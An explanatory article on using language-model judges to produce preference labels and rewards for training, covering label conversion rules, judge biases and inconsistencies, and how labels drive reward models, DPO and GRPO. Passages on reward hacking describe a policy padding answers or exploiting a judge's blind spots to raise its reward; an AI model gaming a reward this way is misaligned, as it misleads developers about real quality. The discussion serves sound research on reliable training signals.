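# AI Judges as a Source of Training Preferences, and the Problem of Supplying Criteria

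## What are judges, preference labels and reinforcement fine-tuning?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing, then train it further to answer questions instead of just continuing the text. This second stage, post-training, needs some signal of which answers are better. At first, nearly all of that signal came from people paid to compare answers. A growing share now comes from other language models, which researchers call judges.

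*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines a judge as taking in one or more candidate texts and returning a score, a ranking or a selection. Many developers use judges only to grade finished models. Using them in training requires more care because the judge's verdicts change the model. A judge that overrates long answers will misstate a finished model's score by a few points, but if it is used in training, it will tend to produce a model that writes long answers.

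### A sum and a diagnosis

Some requests don't need a judge. If a model is asked for 17 times 24, a few lines of code can check whether it answered 408. But suppose it is asked to explain a new diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to a patient in her fifties with no medical training. Good explanations can differ in length, order and wording, and a response can be accurate but needlessly frightening, or kind but wrong about the medicines. A mechanical check can't distinguish between such responses, so a person or a model has to read them.

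DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used both kinds of grading on a single model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model had to put its final answer to certain mathematics problems in a box so that a rule could check it, and a compiler ran its programs against test cases. For requests without a definitive answer, such as creative writing, DeepSeek used a trained model's scores. It used rules wherever it could because it considered them hard to manipulate.

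Rules can check only a limited share of what people ordinarily ask a model to do. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors sort the prompts that customers had sent to an early OpenAI model. Of these, 45.6 per cent asked for a piece of writing and 11.2 per cent for brainstorming. Classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text, the categories most likely to have one right answer, made up 8 per cent in total. The mix today surely includes far more programming, but people still make requests that rules can't check, such as questions from patients about their diagnoses.

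### One turn of the training loop

The loop starts with a prompt, the text of a request. The language model being trained, called the policy, responds to it. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward, where it means the rule that picks the next action. For a language model, the action is normally the whole response, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

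A policy picks each next piece of text partly by chance, so one prompt can yield many different responses, and training depends on that variety. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on about 20,000 medical prompts at the data company Scale AI, sampling sixteen responses to each prompt. For the atrial fibrillation prompt, their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, would receive sixteen explanations.

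A judge can compare two responses and pick the better one (pairwise judging) or score a single response (pointwise judging). Either method can be holistic, meaning the judge gives one overall verdict or score without listed criteria. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, used a holistic score from one to ten as a baseline. Alternatively, developers can give the judge a rubric, which is a set of criteria for a prompt. Each criterion states one requirement for a good response, usually one the judge can answer with yes or no, and some criteria often carry more weight than others. A rubric for the patient's question might require the response to mention the raised risk of stroke and name the symptoms that call for an ambulance, with less credit for avoiding unexplained medical terms. The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues had seven to twenty items, each marked as essential, important, optional or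 a pitfall to avoid.

The judge's output must then take a form that a training algorithm can use. A preference label records that one response to a prompt is better than another, sometimes with a probability. A reward is a number that training is designed to increase. A pointwise score or a rubric total can serve as the reward with little change. Preference labels are usually used to train a reward model, which learns from many comparisons to assign a number to any new response. This saves labour because the trained model can score responses that no person or judge has compared.

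In the last step, an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters, the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make highly rewarded responses more likely. Gunjal and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which rewards each response relative to the others sampled for the same prompt. An explanation that scores 0.6 counts as good if the sixteen responses average 0.4, but as poor if they average 0.8. The loop then repeats with new prompts and the slightly changed policy. Reinforcement fine-tuning is this whole process of generating responses, rewarding them and updating the policy.

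Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. It is not strictly reinforcement fine-tuning, because the policy receives no reward during training, but the policy still learns whatever the labels contain, including mistakes. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) treats training with and without a separate reward model as one process with four parts: a model, data, a source of feedback and an algorithm. The feedback can come from a person, a fixed rule, a reward model or a judge, while the rest of the process stays much the same.

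Whatever supplies the reward, the policy learns to earn it, and the reward is only a stand-in for quality. Reward hacking means raising the reward without the improvement it was meant to measure. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, and a policy can then raise its reward by padding its answers. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence that the responses have improved. To check, researchers can use a reference judge, which is a stronger judge, or a panel of them, used only to measure results and never for training.

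### From human labels to rubrics

The method began with people judging simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train programs on goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as scrambling an egg. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A comparison took three to five seconds, and in some domains people found it easier than giving a score. A reward model learned to predict human preferences from these answers, so people had to review less than 1 per cent of what the program did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to language models, which do not reliably follow instructions when they have only learned to predict text. A team of 40 contractors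 wrote example answers and ranked the language model's responses. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then used it to train the language model. People preferred the responses of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences the model learned were mostly those of their contractors and researchers.

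Human labels were also expensive and had to be collected again whenever the aim changed, and nobody could read and summarise tens of thousands of them. At the developer Anthropic, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human labels for harm with AI labels. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain English, gave a language model a prompt with two responses, and asked which response was better according to one of the principles. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to its predecessors, although it had an advantage because their instructions told them to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Cost has since become a strong argument for AI labels. Lambert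 estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI label less than a cent. But by Lambert's rule of thumb, human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and a good deal of bias, which collecting more labels does not remove.

Verifiable rewards replace the judge with a mechanical check, such as a comparison with a known answer. The name dates from late 2024, when *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) added a last stage of training to an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In this stage, the policy earned a reward only if the check confirmed that its response was correct. The earlier stages used more conventional methods, including DPO. A few months later, DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and a prescribed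 format, trained with GRPO, and obtained a model that works through long chains of reasoning before it answers. Verifiable rewards were meant to fix the unreliability of learned scores, and for mathematics and code they largely did. But they need a known answer or a test to check against, so they don't help with the patient with atrial fibrillation. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds that many of them grade only the end of a long chain of reasoning.

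Rubrics written for a single prompt, which spread through training from 2025, are meant to bring some of that reliability to open-ended requests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to educational measurement. One of the best-known rubric collections, HealthBench, was built to test models, and 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. Gunjal and colleagues turned such lists into rewards, and they point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion. But some rubric criteria still depend on the judge's discretion. A rubric that Lambert reprints, for a request to suggest museum exhibits, first requires exactly five artefacts, which a program could nearly count, and later requires language that "stimulates curiosity and critical thinking", which the judge has to interpret.

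None of these steps replaced the one before. Developers still buy human labels, and Lambert reports that the industry sees them as a major technical advantage. Researchers are also still settling basic questions about rubric methods. *Rubricon* (October 2026) compared two ways of generating rubrics automatically. It trained the same model separately with each, using 1,204 HealthBench prompts, and graded the responses to 500 other prompts against the physicians' criteria. Those criteria were independent of the training, but the same judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored responses in both training and the final test. If that judge consistently misses some kinds of error, the model could have learned to exploit this, and the test would not show it.

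Rubrics also shift much of the work from judging to writing criteria. At seven to twenty criteria per prompt, Gunjal and colleagues' 20,000 medical prompts need 140,000 to 400,000 criteria, several times what HealthBench's 262 physicians produced. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write them from reference answers. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, a paper from Meta, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that using pairwise preferences to extend reinforcement fine-tuning to open-ended tasks inherits the limitations of the judge that labels the pairs. They argue that it also creates a bottleneck, because the labels must reflect criteria as varied and robust as real requests demand. They describe the bottleneck in their introduction, citing earlier work, but their experiments test a way of writing better rubrics, not whether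 a shortage of them limits training.

Three questions follow from their argument. How do developers turn a judge's output into labels that a policy can learn from? What errors does the policy learn from those labels? As this kind of training grows, does the supply of varied, sound criteria limit it, or does it reach some other limit first?

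## How does a judge's output become a preference label?

A preference label identifies a winner and a loser, but a judge often produces something else, such as a written comparison or a score out of ten. Developers need a rule to turn this output into labels. The choice of rule matters because the same judgments can yield one label under one rule and six under another.

Suppose a policy writes four explanations of atrial fibrillation for the patient in the earlier example, and a judge scores them out of ten. Responses A and B get 7, C gets 5 and D gets 3. Four responses make six pairs. The table shows what five common rules do with these pairs, assuming for now that the judge would rank the four responses the same way if it compared them directly.

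| Rule | Labels from A = 7, B = 7, C = 5, D = 3 | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, asked in both orders | A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over D; A and B tie or drop out | Size of each difference; the judge's reasons |
| Soft label from the judge's probabilities | All six pairs, each with a probability; A against B is near 0.5 | The judge's reasons |
| Scores compared, with a gap of more than 2 required | A over D, B over D | Every smaller difference |
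| Best against worst | Either A over D or B over D | C, and all pairs but one |
| Right against wrong, if a check accepts only A and B | A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D | Differences among right responses and among wrong ones |

### Asking for a verdict

The most direct method is pairwise judging with a plain verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known judging prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, in which the judge gives a short explanation and then a final verdict of A, B, or C for a tie. Developers can also offer an "unclear" option or graded scales of preference, as *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) mentions.

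The MT-Bench prompt also tells the judge to ignore the order of the responses, which is difficult for judges. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that order swayed their judges' choices, especially when the judges were smaller models. The usual remedy is to ask twice, swapping the responses the second time. If the same response wins both times, the developer records a label. If the winner changes, the developer drops the pair or calls it a tie. In the example, the judge might pick whichever of A and B comes first. If the developer asked only once, they couldn't tell from the label that order had decided it.

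Some judges fail this check most of the time. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had judges compare three models' responses to instructions from AlpacaEval, which range from requests for information to coding problems. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, swapping the order changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96 per cent of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was far more consistent. Both models date from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to current judges, but they show how much data the rule can remove when the judge is weak.

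Calling a pair a tie usually has the same effect as dropping it, since DPO and standard reward model training both need one chosen and one rejected response. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) filtered out the ties when preparing two sets of human votes for training. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs gets no direct evidence that two responses are about equally good.

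A verdict also omits the size of the differences that remain. A beats C by two points and D by four, but both labels record only a win. The judge may have explained that C names the wrong medicine and that D never mentions stroke, but the labels omit these reasons too. The same loss occurs when developers train the judges themselves with a reward that depends only on reaching the right verdict. As *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* points out, any written reasons in the data then go unused, and the judge gets no direct guidance on how to choose and weigh criteria.

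### Using the judge's probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it picks one. A verdict records only the token picked. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues used the probabilities instead. They presented the two responses as options (A) and (B), took the judge's probability for each option, and rescaled the two numbers to add up to one. The result is a soft label, such as 0.6 and 0.4, whereas a hard label would be 1 and 0.

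Lee and colleagues did the same with the tokens "1" and "2", using Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. Suppose the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.45 and "2" a probability of 0.30, with the remaining 0.25 spread over other tokens. The first response's soft label is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. Lee and colleagues then swapped the order of the responses, repeated the calculation and averaged the two results.

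Averaging the two probabilities can keep a preference even when the verdicts disagree. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.7 against B when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.5, a tie. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the average is 0.65, a mild preference for A. The first rule would drop this pair because the verdicts disagree.

Such mild preferences are informative. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested judges on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. They gave half credit for a tie. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 56.7 per cent when they combined its verdicts from the two orders, and 73.1 per cent when they combined its probabilities before picking a verdict. The probabilities therefore held useful information even about pairs on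 which the model's verdict changed with the order.

The effect on a reward model is easiest to see in the mathematics. The reward model assigns the two responses rewards r₁ and r₂, and these imply a probability that the first is better:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training on a soft label p minimises the cross-entropy, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q equals p. The loss for a label of 0.6 is therefore lowest at a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.4, and for a label of 0.95 at a gap of about 2.9. With a hard label of 1, widening the gap always lowers the loss. Soft labels thus preserve some information about the size of a difference, but they measure the judge's confidence, which can be high even when the difference is trivial.

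Bai and colleagues found that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. They suspected that this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that a response given 60 per cent was the better one about 60 per cent of the time. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before answering, it usually stated its choice there, so the probability that followed was close to 0 or 100 per cent and no longer well calibrated. The policy then learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities, first to between 20 and 80 per cent, which helped slightly, and then to between 40 and 60 per cent, which helped more. But if nearly every probability starts near 0 or 100 per cent, nearly every clamped label is 40 or 60 per cent. A against C and A against D then get the same label again, and the labels differ from hard ones only in being less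 confident.

### Comparing scores

Scoring the four explanations pointwise takes four calls to the judge, whereas comparing all six pairs in both orders takes twelve. Pointwise scoring also removes order effects within a pair, since the judge is given only one response at a time. The developer then gets each pair's label by subtracting one response's score from the other's.

Small gaps between scores may be noise, so a developer can require a minimum margin. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) describe a tolerance of this kind, where two responses count as tied if their scores differ by no more than a set amount, and they recommend keeping it small. With whole-number scores, it matters whether the gap must exceed the margin or only reach it. The four explanations yield two labels if the gap must exceed two points, but five if it only has to reach two.

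The recorded score is normally the judge's single most likely score, but the judge also assigns probabilities to the other scores. Suppose its probabilities for response A are 0.6 for a 7, 0.3 for an 8 and 0.1 for a 6, and for response B they are 0.6 for a 7, 0.3 for a 5 and 0.1 for an 8. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie. The mean score, which multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results, is 7.2 for A and 6.5 for B. Recording only the most likely score discards the other probabilities, including the 0.3 probability of a 5 for B.

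The two methods can produce different winners. For example, a response with a 0.4 chance of a 7, a 0.3 chance of a 4 and a 0.3 chance of a 3 has a most likely score of 7 and a mean of 4.9. It beats a response that is certain to get a 6 if the most likely scores are compared, but loses to it if the means are compared.

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two methods on four judges, using several prompt formats and sets of test questions. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges scored responses one at a time without written reasoning, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent.

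Almost all of that gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17 per cent of pairs, and on those pairs the mean picked the better response 72 per cent of the time. Since a tie earns half credit, breaking the ties added 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 of the 4 points gained. Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35 per cent of pairs, and by the same calculation, breaking those ties added 6.7 of its 7.1 points. So a judge that gives two responses a 7 often still favours one of them, but using only its most likely score discards that preference.

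A finer scale doesn't solve this by itself. When the researchers replaced a nine-point scale with a 99-point one, ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores rose slightly, from 17 to 20 per cent, but ties between its mean scores, rounded to the nearest whole number, fell from 16 to 3 per cent.

Written reasoning narrowed the judge's distribution of scores, which reduced the benefit of taking the mean. Llama-3.1-8B's mean scores were right 72.7 per cent of the time on RewardBench with reasoning and 79.3 per cent without it. Lee and colleagues had found that reasoning consistently brought their judge closer to human preferences, but their judge was choosing between two responses. This difference in format probably explains much of the disagreement, because Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that small judges often needed reasoning when they had to name a winner directly. Without reasoning, for example,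 Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4 to 33.4 per cent.

These experiments measured only the judge's accuracy, and better labels need not produce a better policy. Wang, Song and colleagues tested the effect on the policy by using DPO to train two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one on labels from ordinary five-point scores and the other on labels from mean scores on a 100-point scale. In a test judged by GPT-4o, the first model won 20.9 per cent of comparisons and the second 24.2 per cent. After a correction for response length, the figures were 19.1 and 20.5 per cent. The change in scoring did improve the policy, but the length correction removed more than half of the apparent gain.

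### Best against worst

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of samples. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 pairs, many with similar scores. A simple alternative to using every pair is to keep only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. This suits training loops in which one model both writes and judges the responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 70B supplied its own rewards for three rounds of DPO, and its judging improved along with its ability to follow instructions.

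The rule is useful because it picks the widest gap, so errors in the judge's scores would have to add up to more than four points to put D above A. But it ignores C, so the policy isn't trained on the difference between a good explanation and a fairly good one. That difference matters more as the policy improves and stops producing responses like D.

A labelling scheme also needs a way to break ties at the top. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which pairs judgments instead of responses, breaks them at random. A model writes several judgments of the same response, compares them with one another and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgments become a training pair for the judge. To reduce the effect of position and length on the labels, the scheme gives different weights to wins in first and second position and removes pairs in which the winning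 judgment is too long.

UltraFeedback, a large public dataset, shows how much material such rules can discard. According to *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 scored four responses to each of 63,967 prompts. It saw all four at once, to keep the scores consistent, and rated each for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Four responses make six pairs, so the prompts would give about 384,000 pairs in total, but the dataset lists 340,025. Ties may account for the missing 11 per cent. GPT-4 also wrote a critique of every response, with suggestions for improving it, but a preference label doesn't include this text.

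Ivison and colleagues trained on only 60,908 UltraFeedback pairs, about one per prompt, and chose the pairs in two ways. The model averaged 60.3 across their benchmarks when they used GPT-4's overall score, and 61.0 when they used the average of GPT-4's scores for separate aspects. The responses and the judge were the same in both cases.

In another test, they grouped the responses by the strength of the models that wrote them. For each prompt, they took the highest-scoring response as the winner and a random lower-scoring one as the loser. This rule would pick A or B as the winner and C or D as the loser. Training on responses from strong, middling and weak models gave averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. They concluded that the choice of winner and loser matters more than the quality of the responses. If so, the conversion rule deserves at least as much care as the sampling of responses.

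### Right against wrong

For a mathematics problem, a check may establish only whether each answer is right. Every right response is then preferred to every wrong one, but there is no basis for ranking two right responses or two wrong ones. If k of n responses are right, pairing each with every wrong response gives k(n − k) labeled pairs. With four responses, there are three pairs if one or three are right, four if two are right, and none if all are right or all are wrong.

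*V-STaR* (2024) drew its pairs from all the combinations of one right and one wrong solution, and used them to train a verifier, a model that scores solutions. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained the policy itself on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. In each round, Llama 2 70B wrote 30 solutions to every problem. If 15 of them were right, there would be 225 possible pairs, and if 29 were right, there would be 29, but the researchers used ten pairs per problem.

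The researchers also had to handle problems that yielded no preference pair because the model's solutions were all wrong or all right. When the model never solved a problem, they used a human-written solution as the winner. They dropped problems that it solved every time, a group that grows as the model improves. Over four rounds, accuracy on new problems rose from 55.6 to 81.6 per cent, and in the last two rounds the researchers made the sampling more random, hoping to get enough wrong solutions.

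Labels become scarcer as a policy nears perfect accuracy. If each response is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n responses yield no label is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. For a policy that is right 95 per cent of the time, this chance is 81 per cent with four samples and 21 per cent with 30. The last round of training by Pang and colleagues added only half a percentage point, which they took as a sign that a model can learn only so much from the same problems. Another weakness of the rule is that their check covered only the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning still counted as a winner.

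Shen and colleagues credit this method of pairing right solutions with wrong ones to Ivison and colleagues, but *V-STaR* and Pang and colleagues had both described it some months before them. Ivison and colleagues' paper mainly compares 14 preference datasets and two training algorithms. It describes the pairing only in an appendix, as the way they prepared one of the 14, a set of human-annotated mathematics solutions called PRM800k. For each problem with both a right and a wrong solution, they picked one of each at random, which gave 6,949 pairs.

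The citation also makes their complaint about the limitations of judges less clear. Checking against a known answer involves no judge, so the complaint fits the other four rules much better.

### When the verdicts conflict

A judge's comparisons often conflict with one another or with its scores, although the example assumed that they agree. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of rewards can satisfy all three labels, because A's reward would have to be higher than itself. If the three labels are equally strong, a reward model can do no better than give all three responses the same reward. Labels computed from one set of scores can't form a cycle like this, because numbers always have an order.

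Xu and colleagues measured how often judges break this requirement of consistency, which is called transitivity. GPT-4-Turbo did so on 4 to 8 per cent of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21 to 23 per cent, even though the researchers had averaged the results from both response orders. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when the three competing models were of similar strength. Order effects explained some of the contradictions, but others occurred on instructions where swapping the responses changed none of the verdicts. The researchers suspect that the judge's unstated criteria cause these. The judge might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for kindness and C to A for brevity.

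The obvious remedies had mixed results. Judging the responses in both orders, rather than in one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17 to 44 per cent but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Asking the judge to write out its reasoning weakened the order effects but produced more contradictions. Allowing it to declare ties made both problems worse, while a checklist helped a little.

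Wang, Song and colleagues report higher rates for a newer judge. When GPT-4o compared every pair in sets of four responses, 11.7 per cent of the sets contained a contradiction. For sets of five the figure was 24.3 per cent, though a larger set has more chances to contain one. Most of the contradictions involved ties, where A equals B and B equals C but A beats C.

Contradictions of that kind are weaker evidence against the judge than true cycles. In the example, a tolerance of two points makes A tie with C and C tie with D, while A beats D. The underlying scores are consistent, and the contradiction comes entirely from calling close pairs equal. Much of GPT-4o's apparent inconsistency likewise came from the rule for converting its output into verdicts. Wang, Song and colleagues had counted every disagreement between the two orders as a tie. When they instead added up the judge's probabilities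 from both orders and took the likeliest verdict, the rate for sets of four fell from 11.7 to 2.8 per cent, and agreement with human-checked verdicts rose from 78.7 to 81.5 per cent.

Conflicts between scores and comparisons were harder to remove. Across 10,800 pairs, GPT-4o's scores on a five-point scale conflicted with its direct comparisons 28 per cent of the time. This figure includes outright reversals, but also pairs with equal scores and a clear verdict, and pairs with unequal scores and a tied verdict. Using mean scores on a 100-point scale lowered it only to 22.6 per cent, so coarse scoring can't be the main cause. A developer who switches from comparisons to scores will probably get noticeably different labels from the same judge.

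Researchers can look for such conflicts before training. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts the fewest verdicts that would have to change to turn a judge's preferences into a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. A simple cycle of three needs one change. *ELSPR* (2025) represents the verdicts as a tournament graph, with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser, and uses it to remove contradictory preferences from the data for training judges. Neither check can establish that the remaining labels are right. A judge that always chose the longer response would pass both, because its verdicts would never form a cycle or change when the order of the responses changed.

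## How do preference labels change a model?

A preference label changes a model only when an algorithm uses it to update the policy's parameters. Developers have three main ways to do this: a reward model, DPO, or a judge inside the training loop, where its verdicts become rewards as soon as the policy has written its responses. The three are more similar mathematically than they look, and differ more in cost and in whether the judge ever evaluates the policy's current responses or only those some model wrote months ago.

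### Through a reward model

The formula that turned a gap between two rewards into a probability, in the discussion of soft labels, is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. With hard labels, a reward model learns by reducing this loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The reward model gives a response y the reward r(x, y), and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability.

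Suppose a label puts explanation A above C. If the reward model gives both the same reward, the loss is 0.69. A gap of 2 in A's favour lowers it to 0.13, and a gap of 2 in C's favour raises it to 2.13. The loss is also steeper where it is higher, so a label that contradicts the current rewards changes the model much more than one that fits them. A wrong label on an obvious pair therefore changes the model more than a correct label would.

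The loss depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change it. The reward model learns that response A is preferred to response C, but not whether either would serve the patient well.

Training a model this way may not take many labels. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, used the same loss to teach models to rate political texts, for instance on how negative a campaign advertisement is. With as few as 1,000 labelled pairs, small models could outperform prompted ones with a hundred times as many parameters. But the models were trained to rate one narrow quality at a time, which is easier than rating answers to every kind of request.

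Reinforcement fine-tuning then adjusts the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, and E is the average over prompts and over the responses that π writes to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over those same responses, and π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x. The divergence is zero when the two models match and grows as they drift apart. The constant β sets the price of drifting. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, include this penalty to keep the policy from degrading as it chases reward.

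### Directly, with DPO

DPO rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximises the objective above gives each response the probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x). The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves

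loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β ln[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)])

The policy's own probabilities replace the reward model. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note the practical advantage that the gradient of this loss can be computed exactly, while reinforcement fine-tuning has to estimate its gradient from samples.

They set β to 0.1. At the start of training both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Making A twice as likely and C half as likely lowers the loss only to 0.63. For the policy to imply a 90 per cent preference for A, the odds of A against C have to grow 3.5 billion-fold. If A is a 300-token explanation, raising the probability of each token by about 8 per cent is enough, because the probability of the whole explanation is the product of its token probabilities.

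The loss also falls even if A becomes less likely, provided that C's probability drops faster. As with a reward model, hard labels set no limit on the gap, so training can keep widening it. Guo and colleagues also tested two relatives of DPO that have a stopping point. IPO aims for a gap of fixed size, and SLiC ignores a pair once its gap is wide enough.

### With the judge inside the loop

A developer who can call the judge during training needs no stored labels. Lee and colleagues tried this in one version of their method, which skipped the reward model and took rewards straight from an off-the-shelf language model. GRPO suits the arrangement because it only needs rewards for a group of responses to the same prompt. If the group has G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

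Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If all four explanations fail to mention stroke, the best of them still earns a positive advantage.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give the full objective, which training maximises:

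average of min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) Aᵢ) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability that the policy now gives token t of response i, divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the response. The average runs over the tokens of each response and then over the group. The clip function keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.3 in their settings, so that a single batch of verdicts can't move the policy very far. They set β to zero because the penalty hadn't helped. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so if an excellent explanation contains one wrong dose, training reinforces the wrong dose along with the rest.

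So far the rewards could be pointwise scores. In their pairwise version, Liu and colleagues define a response's reward as its win rate against the rest of its group:

rᵢ = (1 / (G − 1)) × Σ w(i, j), summed over every other response j

where w(i, j) is 1 if the judge prefers i and 0 if it prefers j. Their judge had to name a winner, but a tie can count as half. The table applies both kinds of reward to the four explanations.

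| | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Advantage from scores | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 | 0 |
| Win rate | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Advantage from win rates | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.47 | −1.41 | 0 |

The mean win rate is always one half, because each comparison is worth exactly one point however good the responses are. (Liu and colleagues give the mean as zero, which is true only after GRPO has subtracted the mean.) The average reward therefore can't rise during training, so Liu and colleagues had to track progress by comparing the policy with a fixed outside model, GPT-4o.

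*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that when a group has only two responses, GRPO depends only on which one is better, the same information that a hard preference label records. Rewards of 7 and 3 give advantages of 1 and −1, and so do rewards of 7 and 6.9.

### Stored labels and fresh ones

Developers usually run DPO on a dataset collected earlier, often from other models' responses. Guo and colleagues distinguish two mismatches. The stored responses may differ from the policy's own when training starts, and the policy then moves further from them with every update. A reward model only partly solves this. It can score new responses, but it was trained on old ones and isn't corrected as the policy changes.

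Their alternative keeps the DPO loss but collects fresh labels during training. At each step the current policy writes two responses, a judge picks one, and the algorithm updates the policy on that label. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 this way, with a large version as the judge. In summarising Reddit posts, the win rate of DPO with stored labels rose at first, then dropped sharply at around step 3,500, while the win rate with fresh labels kept rising. Human raters preferred the fresh-label model's summaries 64 per cent of the time and the stored-label model's 8 per cent, with ties making up the rest. For helpful dialogue the figures were 59 and 20 per cent.

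The comparison changed the source of the labels as well as their freshness, because the stored labels came from people and the fresh ones from the judge. The source probably isn't the main explanation, though. In a four-way contest, raters chose fresh-label DPO 58 per cent of the time, stored-label DPO 7 per cent, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning from AI feedback 3 per cent. Fresh labels also let the developer change the criteria without collecting a new dataset. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer shorter responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and quality stayed above the starting model's.

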